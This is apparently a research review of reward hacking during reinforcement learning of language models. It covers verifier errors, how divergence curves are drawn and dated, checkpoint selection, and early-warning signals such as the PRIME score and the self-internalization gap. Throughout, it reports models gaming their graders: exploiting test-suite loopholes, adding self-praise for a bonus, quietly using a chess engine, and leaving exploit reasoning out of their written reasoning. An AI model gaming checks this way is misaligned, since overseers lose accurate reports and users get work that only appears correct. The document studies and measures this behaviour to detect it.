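The team examined all 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a newly credited criterion. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

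### Did the answers get worse or just stop improving?

In the medical runs with the weak verifier, panel reward at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward was only 0.45% to 1.81% below its own peak across all three policy sizes. This is closer to a plateau than to the fall that Gao and colleagues measured in chat models.

The fall was clearer on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter medical policies on 1,000 of its examples every 50 training steps and used GPT-4.1 to grade the responses. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and dropped to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The questions, rubrics and grader all differed from those used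 in training, so the fall is unlikely to be specific to the panel's judgments. But each configuration had only one training run, and another random seed might have produced a different peak.

The study also proposes an early-warning metric that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A panel that applies a rubric perfectly still can't detect a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. They did this for the medical run with the strong verifier, where proxy and panel reward had stayed close.

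The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its overall score fell by 1.02.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that ruled something out or required a judge to check whether a claim was true carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric.

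The judges had no rubric, but their prompt listed five qualities to score, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions put a policy that has learned to write long answers at a disadvantage, so they may explain part of the reversal. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, though their verdict would be the best evidence of which judgement was right.

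HealthBench scores kept improving during the same run. Its rubrics also give about three quarters of their weight to whether a response includes particular content, so it may miss the same faults. A developer who checked only the panel and HealthBench would have seen the two gold measures agree and had no reason to stop training.

### Errors that the proxy and the panel share

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on 200 questions, with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They report macro-F1, a score out of 100. The F1 for passes is high when a grader finds most of the experts' passes and the passes it gives usually agree with theirs. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for fails.

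| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's agreement with human experts is within the range that other studies report for agreement between experts, which supports using the panel to reveal the weak verifier's errors. But the strong verifier agrees with the experts just as well as the panel does. The panel rejects 15% to 28% of the criteria newly credited by the strong verifier, and these agreement scores give no reason to think that the panel is usually right in those cases.

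The unanimous panel is also no closer to the experts than its individual members are. If the three models made independent mistakes, requiring them to agree should have removed many of those mistakes. Either the models tend to make the same mistakes, or the experts are too inconsistent for any grader to score much above 80. On the main datasets, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the judges could agree this often without being correct.

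The expert check used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against any of these verifiers. A grader can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers that training has shifted towards its weaknesses, as the programming evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel and the verifiers may share errors. As in the chat experiments, shared errors would not show up in the gap.

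### Rollouts too long to inspect

The answers in the Scale AI study were single texts of at most 2,000 tokens, written without tools. The changes in METR's 2026 study were also short, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. Experts can read that much closely, but for a database of 30,000 lines they have to sample parts of it, run some tests or rely on the agent's own account. Each of these shortcuts makes them more like the evaluators who had ten minutes to judge a program.

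Reading the finished work may not be enough, even when it is short. In METR's 2025 study, the agent had internet access and sometimes found the human developers' solution online. The reviewers discovered this by checking how the agent had worked, and they excluded those runs. Graders therefore need the record of tool calls as well as the result, and on a long task that record can be far longer than the result.

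Experts can regrade a few rollouts with no time limit to check how much time pressure affects their verdicts. If the longer inspection changes more verdicts for late checkpoints than for early ones, the quick grades are becoming less reliable as training proceeds.

### Instructions that leave "cheating" undefined

Experts can also disagree because the task itself is unclear. One issue in METR's 2025 study called for a function that runs a given operation on every element of an array. The agent's version also returned the array, while the human version returned nothing, and the instructions didn't specify which was right. OpenAI says similar problems arise in coding benchmarks because people wrote the original bug reports and fixes for each other, often during a long discussion.

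In tests for reward hacking, this ambiguity can change the whole result. Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which a prompt told GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, that it was being tested on its "ability to play chess" (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang linked a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning", without the definition, reduced engine use to one game in ten.

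Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original prompt couldn't be used to distinguish them. Brendan Long objects in a comment that users need to know beforehand that a model will do what they intend, and can't try many wordings to find one that works. Hoang tested 41 wordings. The new ones come close to stating the rule, so the experiment shows that the model usually follows a clear instruction, but not how it understood the vague one.

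Under the original prompt, a grader who thinks the engine was allowed would record a hack rate of zero for those 20 games, while one who thinks it was forbidden would count all 19 of the model's wins as hacks. More grading would not resolve that disagreement. Researchers have to decide what counts as cheating before grading starts, give the agent and the graders the same rule, and report separately any rollouts that the rule doesn't cover.

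## How is a divergence curve drawn, and when does the divergence begin?

A divergence curve plots proxy and gold reward together over training. Two researchers who grade the same checkpoints can still draw different curves, and they can disagree about when the rewards diverged if they define the start of divergence differently.

### One run, three onsets

The table shows an invented run with eight checkpoints. Both scores are pass or fail, and every rollout that passes the gold measure also passes the proxy, so the hack rate equals the gap.

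| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap = hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The divergence begins at checkpoint 3 if we define its onset as the point where the gap between proxy and gold reward exceeds 0.05, at checkpoint 5 if we define it as the first fall in gold reward, and at checkpoint 7 if we define it as the point where the hack rate reaches one half. Gold reward is still rising at checkpoint 3, and by checkpoint 7 it has returned to its starting value.

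Engineers who want to repair the verifier before hacks spread need the gap rule, while a developer deciding which checkpoint to keep needs the peak of gold reward. The one-half rule dates the onset too late for either purpose, but noise rarely triggers it, so it is convenient for comparing many runs. *SimHack* uses it, dating the onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. The rule gives no date for a run whose hack rate levels off below one half, like the Countdown-Code model that settled at about 19%.

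The choice matters in real runs too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. By the paper's threshold of 0.25, hacking began around step 160, about sixty steps after the gold peak. Between those steps, the policy wrote more solutions that passed the proxy but only partly satisfied the gold measure. The paper classes these as honest, which is also why its final hack rate (about 0.65) is lower than the final gap (0.74).

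A rule based on falling gold reward misses hacking that leaves gold reward flat. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wahi checks for overoptimization by comparing each step with the next. When gold reward is flat, measurement noise alone makes it appear to fall in about half of these comparisons.

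### Training steps or KL distance

Training steps are the natural horizontal axis for deciding when to stop a run. KL distance is better for comparing runs that use the same training method but change the policy at different speeds. Gao and colleagues' formulas apply only to curves plotted against KL distance.

KL distance can stall or shrink while training continues, so a curve plotted against it may have several checkpoints at nearly the same horizontal position. KL distance is also a sum over tokens, so an agent whose rollouts grow longer can move to the right on the plot even if its individual choices have changed no more than before.

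Researchers also need to state whether they sum the KL distance from the starting policy over a whole rollout or average it per token. *Better Call Reward* reports values of 0.00093 at step 15 and 0.00725 at step 45, and accuracy fell by 17 points between those steps. If these values are totals, the policy had barely moved, but if they are per-token averages, the total over a 136-token answer (the mean length at step 5) would be about 1 nat by step 45. The simplest solution is to plot the curve against training steps and give the KL distance at each checkpoint.

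### Same tasks, same software, same scale

Training logs contain the proxy reward for every step, but each step uses different tasks, and a batch of easy tasks raises the curve. So researchers run every checkpoint on one fixed set of tasks and calculate both rewards from the same rollouts. For the three early checkpoints in *Better Call Reward*, the proxy rewards come from training batches and the accuracy from 84 held-out questions, so subtracting one from the other would not measure the gap between proxy and gold reward.

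The evaluation software also has to stay fixed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on small training runs, reports two evaluations of the same search agent, on 500 questions per dataset, that averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma doesn't resolve the conflict but lists possible causes, including the question file, the description of the search tool and the rule for extracting answers. If one of these changed between two checkpoints, the resulting drop in score would look like a collapse in the policy.

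The spacing of graded checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date the onset of divergence. A researcher who graded only checkpoints 1, 4 and 7 of the invented run would see gold rewards of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.38, and the peak could lie anywhere between checkpoints 1 and 7. Saving a checkpoint takes only storage, but grading it may take hundreds of hours of expert time. Developers can therefore save many checkpoints, grade a few, and then grade more around the apparent peak.

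The two rewards are easy to put on one scale when both are pass rates. Otherwise, as Wahi points out, the gap changes with the proxy's units and offset. A proxy that always scores 0.2 too high shows a gap of 0.2 even though it ranks every answer correctly. Subtracting the starting policy's gap removes a constant offset but doesn't correct for different units. Wahi recommends reporting both rewards alongside any gap.

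### Smoothing and error bars

Smoothing makes a noisy curve easier to read, but it can move the onset. If each point in the invented run is the average of the latest three gold rewards, the first fall comes at checkpoint 6 instead of 5. An average centred on each checkpoint leaves the first fall at 5, but calculating that point requires the reward from checkpoint 6. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that a moving average over checkpoints made rankings of models partway through training agree better with the final rankings. That supports smoothing for comparing runs, but a plot used to date the onset should also show the unsmoothed points.

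Error bars over tasks show how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks. For a pass rate near 50%, Verma gives 95% margins of about ±16 points with 36 questions, ±10 with 100, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. If each checkpoint in the invented run was graded on 500 tasks, the fall from 0.55 to 0.54 is a difference of five tasks and could easily be chance.

Verma says 500 questions are enough to tell apart two checkpoints that differ by 5 points. This is slightly optimistic, because the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is about ±6.2 points. With that margin, gold reward in the invented run is clearly below its peak only at checkpoint 6. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints usually narrows the margin.

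The gap is often easier to measure than a change in gold reward, because the proxy and gold scores come from the same rollouts and task difficulty largely cancels. At checkpoint 3, with 500 rollouts on different tasks, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.056 to 0.104, which lies entirely, though only just, above the 0.05 threshold.

None of these margins covers variation between training runs. *SimHack* treats the onset as a probability distribution because hacking can begin at different times in repeated runs of the same recipe. Measuring this variation requires several runs, and averaging their curves can mislead. Suppose that gold reward drops suddenly from 0.6 to zero in three runs, at steps 100, 200 and 300. The average falls by 0.2 at each of those steps, which looks like a gradual decline. Anyone testing whether agents share the gradual change seen in chat models should plot the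 runs separately.

### A rolling correlation and a "regret gap"

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes/no legal question. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Over 476 steps, the smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. By the end, the policy had mostly stopped giving an answer, as the share of responses with the required "Yes" or "No" line had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%.

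A plot of their logged gold reward would show a plateau, even though accuracy falls steeply. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. The reported percentages imply a mean reward of 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards.

One of the study's two summary statistics for the divergence is the rolling correlation between proxy and gold reward over 128 points, which ended at −0.020. With 32 responses per step, the window covers only about four steps, during which the policy hardly changes. The correlation therefore mainly measures whether responses with higher proxy rewards are more often correct, not whether the two curves are moving in opposite directions.

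The two correlations differ widely in the invented run. Across the rollouts of a single checkpoint, the correlation between passing the proxy and passing the gold measure drops from 0.96 at checkpoint 1 to 0.20 at checkpoint 8, and never becomes negative. The correlation between the average proxy reward and the average gold reward over the last four checkpoints is −0.94. A paper therefore has to specify which correlation it reports. In the legal study, the correlation stayed near zero for most of training, which shows that the proxy had little to do with correctness but not when the divergence began.

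The other statistic, the regret gap, subtracts the gain in gold reward from the gain in proxy reward:

regret gap = (proxy now − proxy at start) − k × (gold now − gold at start)

The constant k converts gold reward into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it as the slope of proxy reward against gold reward over the first tenth of training, a period in which they assume the two move together. The final divergence of 1.097 means the policy gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in gold reward.

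The assumption behind k looks doubtful. The first tenth of training ends at about step 48, and accuracy on the held-out questions had already fallen from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 while proxy reward rose. The regret gap also fluctuated, reaching values near 2, so the final figure of 1.097 depends on where the run stopped. That figure is in units specific to this proxy, so it can't be compared with a gap from another study.

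There was only one training run, and the cause of its missing answers is uncertain too. The software cut responses off at 256 tokens, the average response in the second half of training was 250 tokens long, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The policy may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or its responses may have been cut off before they reached one. Regrading the final checkpoint with a higher token limit would help settle this.

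Sahoo and Shenk also designed a diagnostic that scored how lawyerly a response looks, but the score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, whether or not it was correct. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be independent of the proxy's features.

### CHERRL: a clean judge plus a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know what the policy will exploit. A language model judge scores each answer against a rubric, and this clean score serves as the gold reward. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus if it is present:

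proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 1 or 0.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and on medical conversations from HealthBench. For each dataset, they tried four features one at a time: particular words, a particular layout, warm closing phrases and self-praise. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and proxy reward kept climbing while clean reward levelled off or fell. The policy did not learn to use warm phrases on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect these features were too rare in those domains for it to discover them in time.

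CHERRL's onset rule has two conditions, which both have to hold at the same step:

- The mean gap reaches a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- Among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the share containing the feature reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. Text-matching rules, rather than the second judge, identify the feature here.

The team averages both quantities over five steps, then dates the onset using each of the 12 pairs of thresholds. They take the most common date as the reference onset and the earliest and latest as its range. They needed these dates to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs.

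| Setting | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The range shows how sensitive a date is to the thresholds. It is widest for the layout, which spread gradually. Each row describes one run, so the range isn't a confidence interval for the onset in a new run. Five members of the team labelled 120 outputs without knowing which training step each came from. They agreed closely on whether the feature was present, which supports the labels but doesn't verify the dates.

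The joint rule guards against false alarms from a feature that is common but unrewarded, or from a few rewarded outputs, but it cannot detect a loss of quality. Subtracting the clean reward from the proxy reward leaves only the bonus, so the gap is always half the share of outputs that receive it. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs receive the bonus, whether the answers are getting better or worse.

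The hacking policies scored lower on separate tests than a policy trained without the bonus. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the original model scored 31.7, the policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3, and the three policies that hacked on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The self-praise policy fell to 36.1, but the other two hacking policies scored 43.2 and 44.4. Because both scores are slightly above the original model's, a developer without the control run would have seen these two policies as modest successes.

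The clean judge is itself a model. Two of the researchers regraded outputs from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonable agreement, but we can't tell from an average error whether the judge began to score outputs too highly as training went on.

### Does the odds ratio explain the timing?

Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a feature sooner if the feature tends to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces both. To test this, they took outputs from the first 60 steps and counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. The odds ratio is the odds that a successful output contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful output. If the feature appears in 10 of 100 successes and 20 of 100 failures, the ratio is (10/90)/(20/80), or about 0.44.

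In the table, the three settings with the lowest odds ratios have the latest onsets. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With only six runs, that is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

The team reports that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but its figures cast doubt on this. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout on VerInstruct has an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316. The particular words on HealthBench have a lower ratio, 0.79, yet their onset comes earlier, at step 133. The order is also wrong with a bonus of 1.0, and it is wrong with all three bonus sizes when the team calculates the ratios from the first 30 steps. The odds ratio may contribute to the timing, but these results don't establish it as the explanation. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which the team uses to explain the two settings without hacking.

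Their account of what happens after the onset has better support. The layout spread much more slowly than the other features, and when the team directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. The layout's share took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

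When a developer picks the highest-scoring checkpoint, luck can add several points to its score. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 50%, and the developer grades each on a different set of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the eight will average about 57%. If all eight are graded on the same tasks, their errors are partly shared and the overstatement is smaller.

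Verma found that one checkpoint of the search agent scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question sets when tested on about 36 questions from each. On 500 questions from each, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect across 75 training runs. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that scored best on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the half used to choose it and 0.05 points higher on the other half.

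These runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by only 3.5 points. Choosing the right checkpoint matters more when gold reward collapses. In the invented run, checkpoint 4 beats checkpoint 8 by 28 points, far more than luck could explain with a few hundred tasks, though checkpoint 4's measured score of 0.55 may still be somewhat too high.

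Statistical corrections can reduce the overstatement. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same problem in model leaderboards and finds that correcting the winner's score makes it more realistic, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

### Repeated use turns the gold measure into a proxy

Developers usually use the gold measure more than once, for example to choose a KL penalty, compare two versions of the verifier and decide which runs to continue. With 20 runs of eight checkpoints each, they choose among 160 checkpoints. If all 160 were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score on 500 tasks would be about 6 points too high.

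The developers select for the gold reward in this process, much as best-of-n sampling selects for a proxy, even though the policy never trains on the gold reward. They keep whatever scores too high on the gold measure. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automated systems that repeatedly revise their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. Small test sets could not reliably distinguish the versions. In some runs with 16 test items, between six and nine versions tied for first place. The starting version's score on different sets of 16 ranged from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

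Testing on new tasks removes the part of the overstatement that comes from luck, but not consistent grading errors. If a gold judge scores long answers too high, developers who select runs by its scores will favour runs with long answers, and the judge will also score those answers too high on new tasks. The final check therefore needs new tasks and, if possible, a different kind of grader.

Chang and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint before the independent evaluation. For a divergence curve, developers would also set the rule for when divergence begins in advance, then grade the starting policy, the chosen checkpoint and the last checkpoint together, only once, and report the results whatever they are. If a disappointing result leads them to adjust the training, they have used that evaluation to make a decision and will need a different one for the next final check.

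## Which signals warn of divergence while training is under way?

A divergence curve needs gold scores, and these may arrive long after training has moved on. Developers who want to step in during a run need an early-warning metric that they can calculate as training proceeds. To be useful, the metric has to meet three conditions:

- It changes before gold reward falls, with enough lead time for someone to act.
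- It rarely goes off while the policy is improving honestly.
- It works without the gold score. Developers who had that score at every checkpoint would simply plot it.

A reported lead time also depends on which event it is measured against. In the invented run with eight checkpoints, gold reward started to fall two checkpoints before the hack rate reached one half. An alarm that goes off one checkpoint before the hack rate reaches one half is therefore one checkpoint too late to warn of the fall in gold reward.

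### Why most early alarms are false

Suppose 2% of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, and an alarm catches 80% of the hacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the honest rollouts (its false-positive rate). It then flags 16 of the 20 hacks and 49 of the 980 honest rollouts. Its precision, the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks, is 16/65, or about 25%.

If hacking spreads to 20% of rollouts, the same alarm flags 160 hacks and 40 honest rollouts, so its precision rises to 80%. The alarm is therefore least precise when hacking is rare, which is when a warning would help most.

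An alarm with 25% precision can still save a lot of work. At half an hour per rollout, experts could read the 65 flagged rollouts in about 33 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take 500 hours. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged rollouts, because the alarm missed four hacks.

Developers can also watch how the number of flags changes. With no hacks, this alarm would flag about 50 rollouts in 1,000, give or take 7 (one standard deviation), so a count of 65 suggests that something has changed. But this works only if the false-positive rate stays the same. If training makes the answers longer and the rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, the alarm will flag about 65 rollouts even if none of them are hacks.

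Alarms used over a whole run have a similar problem. If an alarm has a 5% chance of going off by mistake at each of 40 checkpoints, and the mistakes are independent, it will go off at least once in 87% of healthy runs. To measure this false alarm rate, researchers have to test the alarm on runs that stay healthy as well as on runs that go wrong.

### A forerunner from chat training

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a warning inside the reward model. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short internal representation, and its training penalizes it for keeping information that doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. When a policy overoptimized, many of its answers became outliers among these representations. The researchers' Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's answers deviate in this way. They propose using it to stop training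 early and to choose training settings when no gold model is available.

The index meets the third condition, but it needs a reward model with the compression step, since Miao and colleagues report that the outliers did not appear in models without it. It also can't be applied to a test suite, which has no internal representation to examine. Their main evidence is that outliers and overoptimization occur together, which supports using the index to stop training near the peak of gold reward more than using it as an early warning. They tested the index on chat answers, not on multi-step agents.

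### Asking the policy about its verifier

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for warning signs in the policy itself. It hypothesizes that a policy learns to reason about its verifier before it starts reward hacking, and calls this ability PRIME.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes, and the gold reward was the share passed in the complete suite. In this run, gold reward peaked near step 100 and then collapsed while proxy reward kept rising.

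At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the same set of problems with solutions already written, and asked about three things:

- Correctness self-assessment: does this solution really solve the problem?
- Proxy recognition: would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Exploit reasoning: is there a specific way for it to pass such an evaluator and still fail the task?

The policy saw no test results. Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each reply from 0 to 5. In an audit that counted a score of 4 or 5 as high, the two judges agreed on 94% of replies, and human annotators agreed with the judges on 92%. The PRIME score is the share of the prepared hacks for which all three replies score at least 4.

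| Training step (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Correctness self-assessment passes its threshold of 0.25 |
| 47 | Proxy recognition passes 0.25 |
| 100 | Gold pass rate peaks |
| 103 | Exploit reasoning passes 0.25 |
| 124 | PRIME score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Hack rate reaches 0.25 and stays there |

The paper reports that the PRIME score passed 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became frequent at step 164. Gold reward had already been falling for about 24 steps by then, so the score gave early warning of frequent hacking but warned of overoptimization only after it had begun. The paper calls the 0.35 threshold descriptive, but says that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

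Only the first two abilities appeared clearly before the gold peak, and neither is strong evidence of trouble. The judges scored how clear and specific a reply was, without checking whether it was right. At step 40, after correctness self-assessment passed its threshold, the policy still treated 82% of the prepared hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and the policy acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74% of cases. An early rise in the self-assessment score may show only that the policy has become better at giving a definite verdict.

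The researchers also had the judges score the reasoning that the policy wrote while solving problems. This written reasoning omitted about a third of the exploit reasoning that the direct questions brought out, so a monitor that read only the written reasoning would have underestimated what the policy could explain.

### Does the PRIME score add anything to the hack rate?

The PRIME score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the score could predict later hacking without adding any information beyond the current hack rate. To test this, the researchers took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by current hack rate and PRIME score. The table shows each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

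| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In every row, a higher PRIME score goes with more hacking later. Checkpoints that hardly hacked but had a high score went on to hack more (37%) than checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score (25%). A developer who watched only the hack rate would have wrongly expected the second group to hack more later.

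The table compares checkpoints with roughly the same current hack rate, but it doesn't control for training step. If repeated runs tend to start hacking at about the same step, a high score may partly reflect that a checkpoint comes from later in its run. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would. A stronger test would set the threshold on some runs and then count hits and false alarms on new ones.

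### Knowing about a loophole without using it

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40, the researchers made copies of the policy and continued training them with different rewards. In the copy trained with the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. An alarm set to go off at a PRIME score of 0.35 would have kept going off after the policy had almost stopped hacking.

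Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the developers plan to do next. After 80 steps of gold training, the researchers restored the faulty proxy, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score had correctly indicated that the policy could resume hacking quickly, but it did not show that the policy was hacking at the time.

When two of the three loopholes were closed in other copies, hacking moved to whichever one remained. The policy's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. These leads are shorter than the original 40 steps, and they were measured in a policy that had already learned to hack.

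Comparisons between models also show that those with more of this ability do not always use it more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a low PRIME score, 0.10, and a low hack rate, 0.08. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was lower than the 0.65 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.78. A warning threshold chosen for one model may therefore not suit another.

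### Removing the PRIME directions

To test whether these abilities help cause hacking, the researchers computed a direction for each one in the space of the policy's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as it processes text. Each direction is the average activation on high-scoring examples minus the average on low-scoring ones. The researchers then removed the activations' components along all three directions while the policy was running.

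Removing the PRIME directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions built from shuffled labels. Coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered it to 44%. The result supports a causal role for the PRIME directions. But removing them also reduced the number of partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so the paper does not offer removal as a clean remedy.

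The activation scores passed their thresholds at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the policy's answers did. Developers could not have computed these scores during training, because the researchers built the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. To get a warning during training, developers would need directions from a previous run in which hacking had become common, and evidence that those directions also work in the new run.

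The direct questions need no gold scores during training, but the researchers used gold scores to choose the prepared hacks and knew all three loopholes in advance. Developers would have no such examples to ask about if the flaw were unknown. Each task ended with a single submitted program, so the study did not test PRIME on multi-step agents.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge during training. They tested it on the medical and science runs that they also graded with a panel of three models. Despite its name, the self-internalization gap does not subtract gold reward from proxy reward. It measures how different the policy's answers would be if the policy could read the rubric:

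1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate the same quantity for the same answer with only the question in the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

In symbols, for an answer o to question x with rubric C:

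Δ = mean of [ ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, C) ]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the answer divided by its number of tokens. Δ is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If ℓ is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, Δ is the difference, −0.30, and a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without. If Δ later rises to −0.15, the policy has moved closer to writing such answers without the rubric. −Δ estimates the per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy with the rubric and the same policy without it, at one checkpoint. Unlike KL distance, it does not measure how far the policy has moved since training began.

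In all four main runs, Δ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so comparing when they peak is a better test. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. In the runs with the weak verifier, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell, while proxy reward kept rising to the end or nearly to the end.

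The team repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger policies. Δ and the panel's score peaked together for the 7-billion-parameter policy (step 250) and the 14-billion-parameter policy (step 200). For the 32-billion-parameter policy, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Δ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when choosing by proxy reward, so Δ was the better guide but both losses were small on this measure.

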